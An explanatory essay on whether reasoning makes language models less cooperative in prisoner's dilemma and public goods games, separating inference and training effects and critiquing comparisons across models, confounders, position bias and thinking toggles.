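# Does reasoning make language models less cooperative? How experiments try to isolate the effect

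## What would it mean for reasoning to change cooperation?

A large language model replies to a prompt by writing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Since 2024 developers have also released reasoning models, which write out lengthy working before they answer. Researchers test both kinds of model in economic games, where each player's points depend on what everyone chooses. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models cooperate less in these games than models that answer straight away.

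Reasoning may make models less cooperative, but that claim can mean two different things. "Reasoning" can refer to what a model does while it answers or to the training its developer gave it earlier, and either could lower cooperation without the other. It is also possible that neither does, and that reasoning models and other models differ for some unrelated reason. Separating these possibilities takes a little game theory and notation.

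### The two games

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners that gave the game its name, the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

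Experiments on language models usually use a version with points. In Li and Shirado's prompt, each of two players has 100 points and can either keep them or give all 100 to the partner, who then receives double. The table shows the points each player gets from each pair of choices, with the row player's points first.

| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player gives** | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
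| **Player keeps** | 300, 0 | 100, 100 |

Keeping earns the player 100 points more than giving in either column, so game theorists say that keeping "strictly dominates" giving. But if both players keep, they end with 100 each, when they could have had 200 each by giving. A game is a prisoner's dilemma, whatever its story, if a player earns the most by defecting alone, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating alone (here 300 > 200 > 100 > 0).

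The public goods game does the same thing with a group. Four players hold 100 points each, and each either contributes all of them to a common pool or keeps them. The experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally among all four, including anyone who put nothing in. A player who contributes 100 points therefore gets 50 of them back and gives the other three players 150 in total, so the contributor loses 50 points while the group as a whole gains 100.

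| Other players who contribute | Points for contributing | Points for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Contributing loses a player 50 points in every row. But if all four players contribute, each ends with 200, compared with 100 if all four keep their points. Someone who keeps their points while others contribute is a free rider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the similar example of limiting pollution, where each person bears the full burden of polluting less but gets only a small share of the benefit from cleaner air.

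In general, give each of n players an endowment e, let player i contribute cᵢ, and let the experimenter multiply the pool by m before sharing it out. Player i then earns

πᵢ = (e − cᵢ) + (m/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

If player i contributes one more point, their own payoff changes by −1 + m/n, which is negative when m < n. The group's total payoff changes by −1 + m, which is positive when m > 1. So the game is a dilemma exactly when 1 < m < n. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) gives the same condition. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) states it in terms of the amount the giver gets back per point contributed, a = m/n. Its human subjects played in groups of four with a = 0.4, so each token contributed cost its owner 0.6 and created 1.6 for the group.

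The condition can fail without anyone noticing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use a multiplier of 1.6 with seven agents, but the agents first choose between two institutions, each of which shares its pool only among its members. If all seven choose the same institution, each contributed token returns about 0.23 to the giver. An agent alone in an institution gets back 1.6 per token, so contributing is profitable.

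Prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games are both social dilemmas, in which each player earns more by not cooperating, yet all earn more if everyone cooperates. The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a model takes the option that the experimenters designated as cooperative. Not cooperating is the best choice for a player who cares only about its own points in a single round. But Li and Shirado tell the models that future interaction is uncertain, so a player might reasonably give points in the hope of a return later, which means that keeping them isn't the only correct answer and giving them doesn't prove goodwill.

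### What "reasoning" refers to

A model that answers directly makes its choice without writing any reasoning first. The prompt sets out the rules and asks for Option A or Option B. From that text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. If the model gives Option A, the cooperative choice, a 90% probability, it will cooperate in about 90 of 100 runs, which is why Li and Shirado ran each condition 100 times.

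Chain-of-thought prompting changes the instructions without changing the model. The prompt asks for reasoning steps before the answer, or shows worked examples that contain them. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight such examples before school-level mathematics problems and more than doubled the score of the largest models they tested. The method works because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Once the model has written "keeping earns 50 more whatever the others do", the probabilities for A and B may change considerably.

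Two of Wei and colleagues' control experiments tested what the extra text does. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave it more computation but no content. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. In both, the model scored about the same as when it answered directly. So in arithmetic, at least, the benefit came from writing meaningful steps before the answer. Only the games can show whether such steps matter in the same way when a model decides whether to share 100 points.

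Experimenters can easily add reasoning to a game or remove it. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fill in a list with a fixed number of reasoning steps and then a conclusion. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), an experiment on repeated social dilemmas, agents reason by default. For the comparison, the experimenters kept the prompt structure and the rules but removed the request for reasoning and told the agents to output only their action.

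Reasoning training is a different kind of intervention, because it changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into probabilities. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one recipe in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems with a template asking for a reasoning process first and an answer second. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A rule-based check gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping to the format. The training algorithm then compared each reward r with the rest of its group:

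advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 are formatted correctly, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely, without anyone grading the reasoning itself. In 10,400 such steps, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers kept getting longer because longer working earned more reward.

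That model, R1-Zero, was a research prototype. To make R1, the version for general use, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, a further round of imitation training that included writing and other non-reasoning tasks, and a second stage of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained this way reasons at length before it answers, and it may also answer differently when it doesn't reason at all.

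### Four cooperation rates

When we say a drug cured a patient, we are comparing two versions of that patient who differ only in whether they took the drug. Only one version exists, so medical researchers compare randomly assigned groups of patients instead. The comparison is easier with language models, because a researcher can run the same prompt on the same weights with and without reasoning, as often as the budget allows, and nothing carries over from one run to the next.

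For a fixed game, prompt and set of opponents, let Y(w, r) be the cooperation rate of a model with weights w, where r is 0 if the model answers directly and 1 if it reasons first. Let w₀ be the model's weights just before reasoning training and w₁ its weights just after. This gives four rates: Y(w₀, 0), Y(w₀, 1), Y(w₁, 0) and Y(w₁, 1).

| | Answers directly (r = 0) | Reasons first (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
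| **Before reasoning training** | Y(w₀, 0) | Y(w₀, 1) |
| **After reasoning training** | Y(w₁, 0) | Y(w₁, 1) |

The inference effect is the difference along a row: the same weights, with and without reasoning.

inference effect at w = Y(w, 1) − Y(w, 0)

The training effect is the difference down a column: the same way of answering, before and after training.

training effect at r = Y(w₁, r) − Y(w₀, r)

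There are two of each, and nothing forces the two to agree. Reasoning might do little to the untrained weights and a lot to the trained ones. The interaction is the amount by which they disagree:

interaction = [Y(w₁, 1) − Y(w₁, 0)] − [Y(w₀, 1) − Y(w₀, 0)]

Swap the two middle terms and the same expression becomes the difference between the two training effects, so one number covers both disagreements. (Epidemiologists use the same four-term contrast. In *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* an exposure and a variable it acts through stand where weights and reasoning stand here.) Now go from the top left of the table to the bottom right, from an untrained model answering directly to a trained one that reasons. Most terms cancel, and what remains is

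Y(w₁, 1) − Y(w₀, 0) = inference effect at w₀ + training effect at r = 0 + interaction

The last term can account for the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins work alone, so each separate effect is zero, yet the patient recovers. Similarly, training might make a model very good at working out payoffs in writing, a skill that has no effect unless the model can write out its reasoning.

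Each effect also has a plausible explanation. For the inference effect, Li and Shirado point to a 2012 experiment in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who took their time, though later human studies gave mixed results. For the training effect, they suggest that models whose training and testing reward beating others, in board games or exams, may also compete in situations where everyone could gain. The first explanation predicts that the change disappears when the model stops reasoning, while the second allows for it to persist.

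The size of an interaction, and even whether there is one, depends on the scale. Say reasoning takes one model from 80% cooperation to 40% and another from 10% to 5%. The effects are −40 and −5 in percentage points, but identical as ratios, since both rates halved. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of guidelines for medical researchers, warns about this dependence on scale. Percentage points suit the sum above because its terms are added together. But a model that starts at 10% can't fall by 40 points, and this floor effect can be mistaken for a small inference effect. The opposite, a ceiling effect, appears in *The Memory Curse*, where some of the stronger models cooperate 100% of the time in the simpler games with or without reasoning.

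The r = 1 treatment also differs somewhat between the two rows. Untrained weights reason because they are prompted to, while trained weights reason because training made it their default, and usually at much greater length. An experimenter can narrow the difference by asking for similar amounts of text, but some of it will remain and be measured as interaction.

### What comparing two models adds

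Few outsiders can measure all four rates, but they can compare an older model that answers directly (weights a) to a newer one that reasons (weights b). This model-swap comparison measures the difference Y(b, 1) − Y(a, 0).

To see what is in that gap, imagine a twin of the newer model that is identical except that it never had the reasoning training, and call its weights b₀. Subtracting and adding the twin's rate changes nothing:

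Y(b, 1) − Y(a, 0) = [Y(b, 1) − Y(b₀, 0)] + [Y(b₀, 0) − Y(a, 0)]

The first bracket is the earlier sum of the inference effect, the training effect and their interaction. The second contains every difference between the two products that is unrelated to reasoning, such as the pretraining data, the size of the model and how the developer trained it to treat users. Each of these is a possible confounder, meaning something that differs along with the suspected cause and independently affects the outcome. If a company's newer models are also less eager to please, and eagerness to please raises cooperation, its reasoning models will look less cooperative even if reasoning has no effect.

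Li and Shirado acknowledge that models from the same family may differ in other ways, but they assume the models share similar training data and architecture, and so treat reasoning as the main difference between them. In this notation, they assume the second bracket is close to zero. That might be true for a given pair, but the gap can't confirm it, because it is one number and there are four unknowns.

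It also isn't always obvious which bracket a difference belongs in. The second reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps and used rewards for general helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400. Any effect of those 400 steps belongs in the first bracket if the whole pipeline counts as reasoning training, and in the second if only the training on problems with checkable answers counts. Either choice is defensible, as long as it is stated.

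The following example uses invented rates. It describes two ways the world could be, and a model-swap comparison gives the same result in both.

| Invented cooperation rates | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, answers directly: Y(a, 0) | 90% | 90% |
| Twin without reasoning training, answers directly: Y(b₀, 0) | 80% | 80% |
| Twin without reasoning training, reasons first: Y(b₀, 1) | 80% | 80% |
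| Newer model, answers directly: Y(b, 0) | 20% | 80% |
| Newer model, reasons first: Y(b, 1) | 20% | 20% |

The researcher sees 90% against 20%, a gap of 70 percentage points. In Case 1, the inference effect is zero for both the twin and the newer model. Training accounts for 60 percentage points of the gap, and unrelated differences account for the other 10. The newer model may well write a reasoning trace (the text it produces on the way to an answer) that adds up the payoffs and concludes that keeping is best. The trace would look like an explanation, but deleting it wouldn't change the choice, because the trained weights would lead the model to keep the points anyway.

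In Case 2, the entire 60-point drop in cooperation comes from the interaction between training and reasoning, because the rate falls only when the trained model reasons. The twin stays at 80% when it reasons, and the trained model stays at 80% when it answers directly.

The difference matters for practical decisions. A company that already runs the newer model as a negotiating agent, and can turn its thinking on or off, needs to know the inference effect for those weights, Y(b, 1) − Y(b, 0). Turning thinking off restores 60 points of cooperation in Case 2, but in Case 1 it restores none and the company only loses the model's better performance at mathematics.

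A developer deciding whether to train models this way needs to know the training effect for the way customers will use the model. If customers will leave reasoning on, the effect is Y(b, 1) − Y(b₀, 1), which is −60 points in both cases. If they will mostly turn it off to save time and money, the effect is Y(b, 0) − Y(b₀, 0), which is −60 points in Case 1 and zero in Case 2.

A customer choosing between the two models as they come, one answering directly and the other reasoning, can use the 70-point gap without adjustment. They don't need to separate the effect of reasoning from the confounders, because they get both.

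## Why does comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor not settle the matter?

The two 2025 studies that found reasoning models less cooperative rely largely on comparisons between different models, and these show large gaps in cooperation. But the models compared also differ in size, training, age and settings, any of which might affect how a model plays.

### From GPT-4o to o1, and from Gemini to Gemini Thinking

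Li and Shirado had each model play six games, 100 times each. Three measure cooperation: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the dictator game, in which the model decides how much of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. The other three measure whether a model will give up points to punish someone. In the ultimatum game, the model states the smallest share of 100 points it would accept, and if it refuses an offer, both players get nothing. In second-party punishment, the partner has kept their points after the model gave away 50, and the model can give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In third-party punishment, the model can do the same to someone who took points from a bystander.

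The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, and for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version.

| | GPT-4o | o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: gives | 95% | 16% | 96% | 3% |
| Public goods: contributes | 96% | 20% | 100% | 2% |
| Dictator: average share given | 49.6% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| Ultimatum: smallest share accepted | 10.0% | 6.8% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
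| Second-party: punishes | 13% | 4% | 100% | 74% |
| Third-party: punishes | 98% | 59% | 100% | 81% |

The differences in the top two rows are too large to be due to chance. With 100 runs per cell, the margin of error on the 79-point fall from GPT-4o to o1 in the prisoner's dilemma is about 8 points either way.

The dictator game results are puzzling, though. o1 gave nothing in 16% of its runs, and its average and standard deviation are exactly what they would be if it split the points evenly in the other 84%. So o1 usually keeps its points in the prisoner's dilemma but usually gives half of them away in the dictator game, where the partner can't give anything back. This means o1 isn't uniformly greedier than GPT-4o.

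### Seven agents and the option to punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents, all running on the same model, play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round an agent gets 20 tokens, joins one of two institutions and decides how much to contribute to its pool. One institution has no sanctions. In the other, members can spend from a separate allowance of 20 tokens. Each token spent either adds one token to another member's payoff or removes three. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

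The study compares four "traditional" models with reasoning models. It counts a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Developer | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, three effort settings | OpenAI | 9.3 to 12.6 | 0% to 30% |
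| o1-preview | OpenAI | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 5.4 | 69% |

Llama's agents chose the institution with sanctions almost every time, while o1-mini's chose it 28% of the time. The contrast held when the researchers changed the multiplier, the endowment, and the cost and strength of punishment, although they ran each variation only once. They also ran o1-preview and the highest o3-mini setting only once, because of the expense.

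The biggest contrast in the table, 18.7 tokens against 5.4, is between models from different companies. All the reasoning models are OpenAI's, but two of the four traditional models, Llama and DeepSeek-V3, aren't. Averaged over all the models, with each o3-mini setting counted separately, the traditional group contributes 5.9 tokens more than the reasoning group. Among OpenAI's models alone, the difference is 4.8 tokens, about a fifth smaller, and it could still have several causes.

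### What else differs between the models

The most basic difference is the pretrained model each product starts from. Li and Shirado assume, based on close release dates, that models in one family "share similar base training data and architectural foundations". GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o1 in December.

A shared release date is weak evidence that two models have the same foundation, even when they also share a family name and a method of reasoning training. The versions of o1-preview and o1-mini that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used are both dated 12 September 2024, and o1-mini went through the same reinforcement learning pipeline as o1. But OpenAI (2024) described o1-mini as a smaller model "optimized for STEM reasoning during pretraining" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). OpenAI also warned that o1-mini lacks broad world knowledge, which might well include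 knowledge of how people treat each other in groups.

OpenAI advertised o3-mini, like o1-mini, as optimised for STEM reasoning. So four of the five reasoning entries in the public goods study (o1-mini and the three settings of o3-mini) are small models specialised for technical work. The fifth is o1-preview, which the researchers ran only once.

The assumption is more plausible for the Gemini pair. Google described Flash Thinking as an experimental model trained to generate a thinking process, and compared its abilities with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. The two models are probably closely related, but Google trained the Thinking model separately, so the comparison also reflects anything else that training changed.

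A change in preference training could also explain the fall in cooperation. Developers train models on judgements about which answers people prefer, and this can make a model more obliging in general. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and Shirado suggested that models like GPT-4o give so freely because reinforcement learning with human feedback favours cooperative answers. If they are right, o1 may give less because OpenAI changed its preference training between the two models, rather than because o1 reasons.

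Some evidence indicates that more than mathematical ability changed. When OpenAI tested its models with difficult attempts to obtain harmful answers, o1-mini responded safely 93% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. Reasoning may have produced that improvement, or OpenAI may have changed its safety training. Comparing the two models can't separate these explanations, and the same problem arises when comparing how cooperative they are.

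Release date is a proxy for many things that change over time. Newer models have usually been trained on more recent text, which may include more game theory and more discussion of how language models play these games. Li and Shirado did not tell the models that the repeated version of their game would be repeated, partly because a model might have learned in training that cooperation is advantageous in such games. In the other study, every OpenAI reasoning model is newer than both versions of GPT-4o, so release date and reasoning change together.

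The models' settings may also differ. Li and Shirado left almost all settings at each provider's default, which doesn't necessarily make the comparison neutral. One such setting is temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely token. If a model gives Option A a probability of 90% at temperature 1, it will choose A about 99% of the time at temperature 0.5. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set the temperature to 1 for the traditional models but list none for the reasoning models.

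When a model answers directly with one of two options, changing the temperature can strengthen or weaken its preference but can't reverse it. A difference in temperature might therefore explain a few points of the gap between GPT-4o and o1, but not a fall from 95% to 16%. The default amount of reasoning could matter more. For example, OpenAI runs o3-mini at medium effort in ChatGPT, so someone who tests "the default" has chosen a particular amount of reasoning, perhaps without realising it.

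Reasoning models also need a higher output limit, because they write more before answering. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (Affonso, 2026) allowed standard models 4,096 tokens of output and those it classed as thinking models 16,384. If a model reaches its limit before answering, there is no choice to record. When the longest deliberations tend to end in one choice, losing them biases the cooperation rate. Affonso reports that fewer than 1% of responses failed to yield a choice, for every model and game, so missing responses can't have shifted the rates in that study by much. Other studies would need to report the same figure before readers could rule out this bias.

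### The form of the answer

In Li and Shirado's comparison of models, "without reasoning" means that the model was not asked to reason. Each model replied in ordinary text, so a non-reasoning model could still write a few sentences of working before choosing. A program recorded replies that were only "Option A" or "Option B", and GPT-4o extracted the choice from anything longer. GPT-4o took 1.85 seconds on average and o1 took 25.89, so they clearly differed in how much they wrote.

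The order of the options is a bigger worry. Option A was the cooperative choice in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and the choice to punish in the two punishment games that offered two options. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 96, 100, 100 and 100 of its runs in those four games. A model biased toward the first option would produce nearly the same numbers. Li and Shirado suggest that future work shuffle the options to address this kind of position bias.

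If the bias affected the results, part of the drop from 100% to 2% may have occurred because the thinking model no longer favored Option A, rather than because it was less generous. The bias can't fully explain Gemini's results, because the dictator game has no lettered options and the share given still fell from 47.3% to 29.7%. It also doesn't fit the results for GPT-4o, which chose Option A only 13 times in 100 in second-party punishment.

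The traditional models in the public goods study also reasoned, which complicates the comparison in a different way. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to fill in a "reasoning" field before giving its decision. They also told agents to "reason deeply" about strategy when choosing an institution, and showed each agent its own written reasons from the previous five rounds. Llama contributed 18.7 out of 20 tokens under this form of chain-of-thought prompting.

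The text also contained arguments for the agents' choices. One Llama agent wrote that contributing 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", and might influence how others handed out rewards and punishments. Contributing costs an agent tokens in a group of seven, so this plan works only if others reward it. An o1-mini agent that had chosen the institution without sanctions wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The researchers used GPT-4o to classify these justifications, and it found cooperative arguments for 91.5% of contribution decisions by the models that sustained cooperation and 28.1% of those by o1-mini.

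In the notation from earlier, with a for the traditional model and b for the reasoning model, the gap in this study is therefore closer to

Y(b, 1) − Y(a, 1)

than to Y(b, 1) − Y(a, 0). Both sides reason before they choose, though o1-mini also works through the problem at length before it fills in the field. That rules out one simple account of the results, in which any model that writes out its reasons will stop cooperating. If reasoning is responsible for the gap, the cause must be something about trained reasoning, such as its length, its content or what the training did to the weights.

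In one robustness check, which presented the game as a community project, agents gave their decision first and their reasons afterwards. Llama's contribution barely changed, from 18.71 to 18.79 tokens, while o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. This check doesn't isolate the effect of the order of the two fields, because the wording of the whole game also changed, there was only one run, and Llama was already contributing close to the maximum. Agents could also still see their reasons from earlier rounds.

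### How much cooperation changes from one generation to the next

The possible confounders may have only small effects. If they add up to two or three points, they can't explain a gap of 79. To gauge these effects, we need to know how much cooperation varies between models for any reason.

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and calculated a cooperation rate from ten of them. These ten include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most last ten rounds, and the prompt states the number of rounds. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Nine more advanced models played only the fixed strategies. The game software shuffled the options and labelled them with neutral letters.

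Within OpenAI's small models, cooperation nearly vanished. Within Google's Flash models, it rose almost sevenfold.

| OpenAI | Cooperation rate | Google | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | | |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | | |

Some of these steps have nothing to do with reasoning. Cooperation fell by 12 points from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-4.1 Mini, and neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano belong to the same generation and differ by 23 points, so the overall decline that Affonso describes partly reflects a change from mini models to smaller ones.

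Other steps do add reasoning, so the trend is hard to use as a clean measure of drift. Affonso's catalogue lists GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash as non-thinking models. But OpenAI built the GPT-5 models to reason before they answer, and thinking is on by default in Gemini 3 Flash and Google's other thinking models, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*.

Suppose a researcher had only these figures and estimated the effect of reasoning by comparing each model with its successor. They would conclude that reasoning lowers cooperation by 32 points from GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, but that it raises cooperation by 28 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one of those estimates must include a lot besides a general effect of reasoning, and the researcher couldn't tell which from these comparisons alone.

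The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are even stranger. It cooperated in 96% to 100% of Li and Shirado's runs but in only 8.3% of Affonso's rounds. Hostile opponents don't explain the gap, since the model cooperated in only 12.8% of Affonso's first rounds, before anyone had seen a move. The studies differ in their mix of games, the stated number of rounds, the wording and the shuffling of options. The gap is consistent with a strong preference for Option A but doesn't prove that the model has one. The starting point of the largest fall in Li and Shirado's table therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question.

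Affonso's trial counts also need checking. The text reports 54,560 trials for the sixteen-model tournament and about 3,300 for the nine advanced models, but gives a total of only 51,906. The model-by-model catalogue adds up to 51,906, with 47,969 trials in the tournament and 3,937 outside it. The catalogue also lists between 1,529 and 4,532 trials for each tournament model, although the design has them all face the same games and opponents. If the models' rates come from different mixes of opponents, small differences between them may mean little. However, a correction is unlikely to close the gap between 50.3% and 1.5%.

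Affonso also concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how cooperative a model is. Anthropic's four advanced models fit this conclusion, since they all fall between 69% and 72%. But it is hard to reconcile with the results for OpenAI and Google, whose models each span about 50 points. The spread within a company matters more when comparing an older model with a newer one, and a spread this large could hide a substantial effect of reasoning or be mistaken for one.

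### In defence of comparing whole models

People who deploy these systems swap whole models, so the combined result matters to them even if preference training turns out to be the cause. Li and Shirado had groups of four players play ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 groups for each possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. The reported earnings are consistent with counting only the points a group gained beyond what it would have had if every player had kept everything, with a maximum of 4,000. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. Each additional o1 player in a group lowered its total.

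Such results go out of date quickly, however. In Affonso's data, Gemini 3 Pro cooperates 56% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36%. A company that wants to know how its next model will behave has to test that model, because it can't infer the behavior from the old measurement or the label "reasoning model".

The other defence of the comparison is that its result recurs across developers. Li and Shirado tested five families of models, and in all five the reasoning version cooperated less in all three cooperation games. To explain this, confounders would have to lower cooperation at OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. Model age alone doesn't seem to explain it, since Google's newer models cooperated more than its older ones in Affonso's games.

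This is a good argument, but the five families aren't five independent tests. Companies copy each other's training methods, so their model pairs may share confounders. Also, only the OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek pairs compare two different models. If each of those differences were equally likely to go either way, all three would agree one time in four. The other two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, each compare a single model with thinking off and on, which removes most of the confounders.

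## What happens when thinking is switched on and off in one model?

Some models have a setting, called a thinking toggle, that turns their reasoning phase on or off. Experimenters can use it to compare the same weights in both conditions, so the model's size, pretraining data and release date stay the same. In the earlier notation, this comparison measures Y(b, 1) − Y(b, 0), the inference effect in a model that has had reasoning training. Published effects range from no detectable change to a fall in cooperation from 100% to 0%.

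### How the switch works

In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, switching thinking on or off changes only a few characters of the input. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, then answers. When a user turns thinking off by setting `enable_thinking` to false, the software writes both tags with nothing between them, and the model continues from there (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026).

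The same weights can answer with or without thinking because the developers trained them on separate examples of each. They fine-tuned the two flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, on a mixture of both kinds. The smaller models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, learned both modes from the flagships. They first imitated examples, then wrote their own answers while training moved their token probabilities towards a flagship's.

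Anthropic's switch is a parameter, sent with the prompt, that enables thinking and sets a maximum number of thinking tokens. Li and Shirado allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 6,144 thinking tokens within a total output limit of 8,192. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that can run with or without thinking, defines a thinking mode as a control on the number of reasoning tokens. This definition covers both kinds of switch, because the control can be a choice between on and off or any number from zero to a maximum.

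### Which models can really stop thinking

Many recent models let users turn reasoning off, but some offer only levels of reasoning effort. The table draws on five studies that describe how they controlled reasoning: *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) for Claude, *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) for Qwen and DeepSeek V4, *CT0* (2026) for Mistral, *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) for DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) for the Qwen model in which thinking is always on.

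| Model | Control over reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 | On or off |
| DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4 | On or off |
| Mistral Large 4 | On or off |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 | Effort levels |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | Always on |

These controls keep changing. Anthropic's interface accepted a fixed thinking budget in April 2026, but the company has since recommended "adaptive" thinking with low, medium and high effort, according to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026).

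A model's lowest effort level may still involve some reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compared "instant" and "thinking" answers from five models, but one model's instant mode used minimal thinking. Such a comparison measures the effect of additional reasoning, which may be smaller than the effect of reasoning compared with none.

Models also differ widely in how much they reason when thinking is on. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question, and Qwen3.5-397B used 2,639. If reasoning has a smaller effect on Claude than on Qwen in some game, that may be because Claude reasoned less.

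An experimenter can also make a model that always reasons skip that step by inserting an empty reasoning block, as Qwen3's software does. *Entertain, then Cancel* used this method on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The weights stay fixed, but those models were not trained to answer after an empty block, so any change in their behaviour might come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lack of reasoning.

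### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B in a single round

The table gives the results for Li and Shirado's two toggle pairs in the six games described earlier.

| | Claude 3.7, off | Claude 3.7, on | Qwen3-30B, off | Qwen3-30B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: gives | 100% | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| Public goods: contributes | 99% | 93% | 64% | 0% |
| Dictator: average share given | 41.0% | 32.1% | 50.0% | 9.9% |
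| Ultimatum: smallest share accepted | 20.1% | 22.1% | 27.5% | 21.2% |
| Second-party: punishes | 92% | 74% | 96% | 57% |
| Third-party: punishes | 97% | 100% | 100% | 59% |

With thinking on, all three measures of cooperation fall in both models, but by very different amounts. Claude still cooperates almost every time, whereas Qwen stops cooperating altogether in the first two games.

Claude's cooperation fell so little in those two games that the choice of statistical test matters. Li and Shirado report both falls as significant at the 5% level, but their test relies on an approximation that is poor when there are only four or eight refusals. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use that approximation, gives p-values of about 0.12 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.06 for public goods. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if thinking had no effect.) The two games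 together are more convincing than either alone, since Claude refused to cooperate once in 200 runs without thinking and 11 times in 200 with it.

The result is clearer in the dictator game, where Claude gave away 8.9 fewer points out of 100 when it thought first, with a margin of error of about 2 points. This game may also be the better measure for Claude, because gifts can be any size from 0 to 100 and can therefore show a small shift that a ceiling effect would hide in the other two games.

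Qwen has the opposite problem in public goods, where its cooperation rate fell 64 points to zero and could not fall further. In the dictator game, it gave exactly half in every run with thinking off. With thinking on, the average and standard deviation of its giving are close to what they would be if it gave half in one run out of five and nothing in the rest.

As with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker preference for Option A could explain part of Qwen's change, but not the dictator result.

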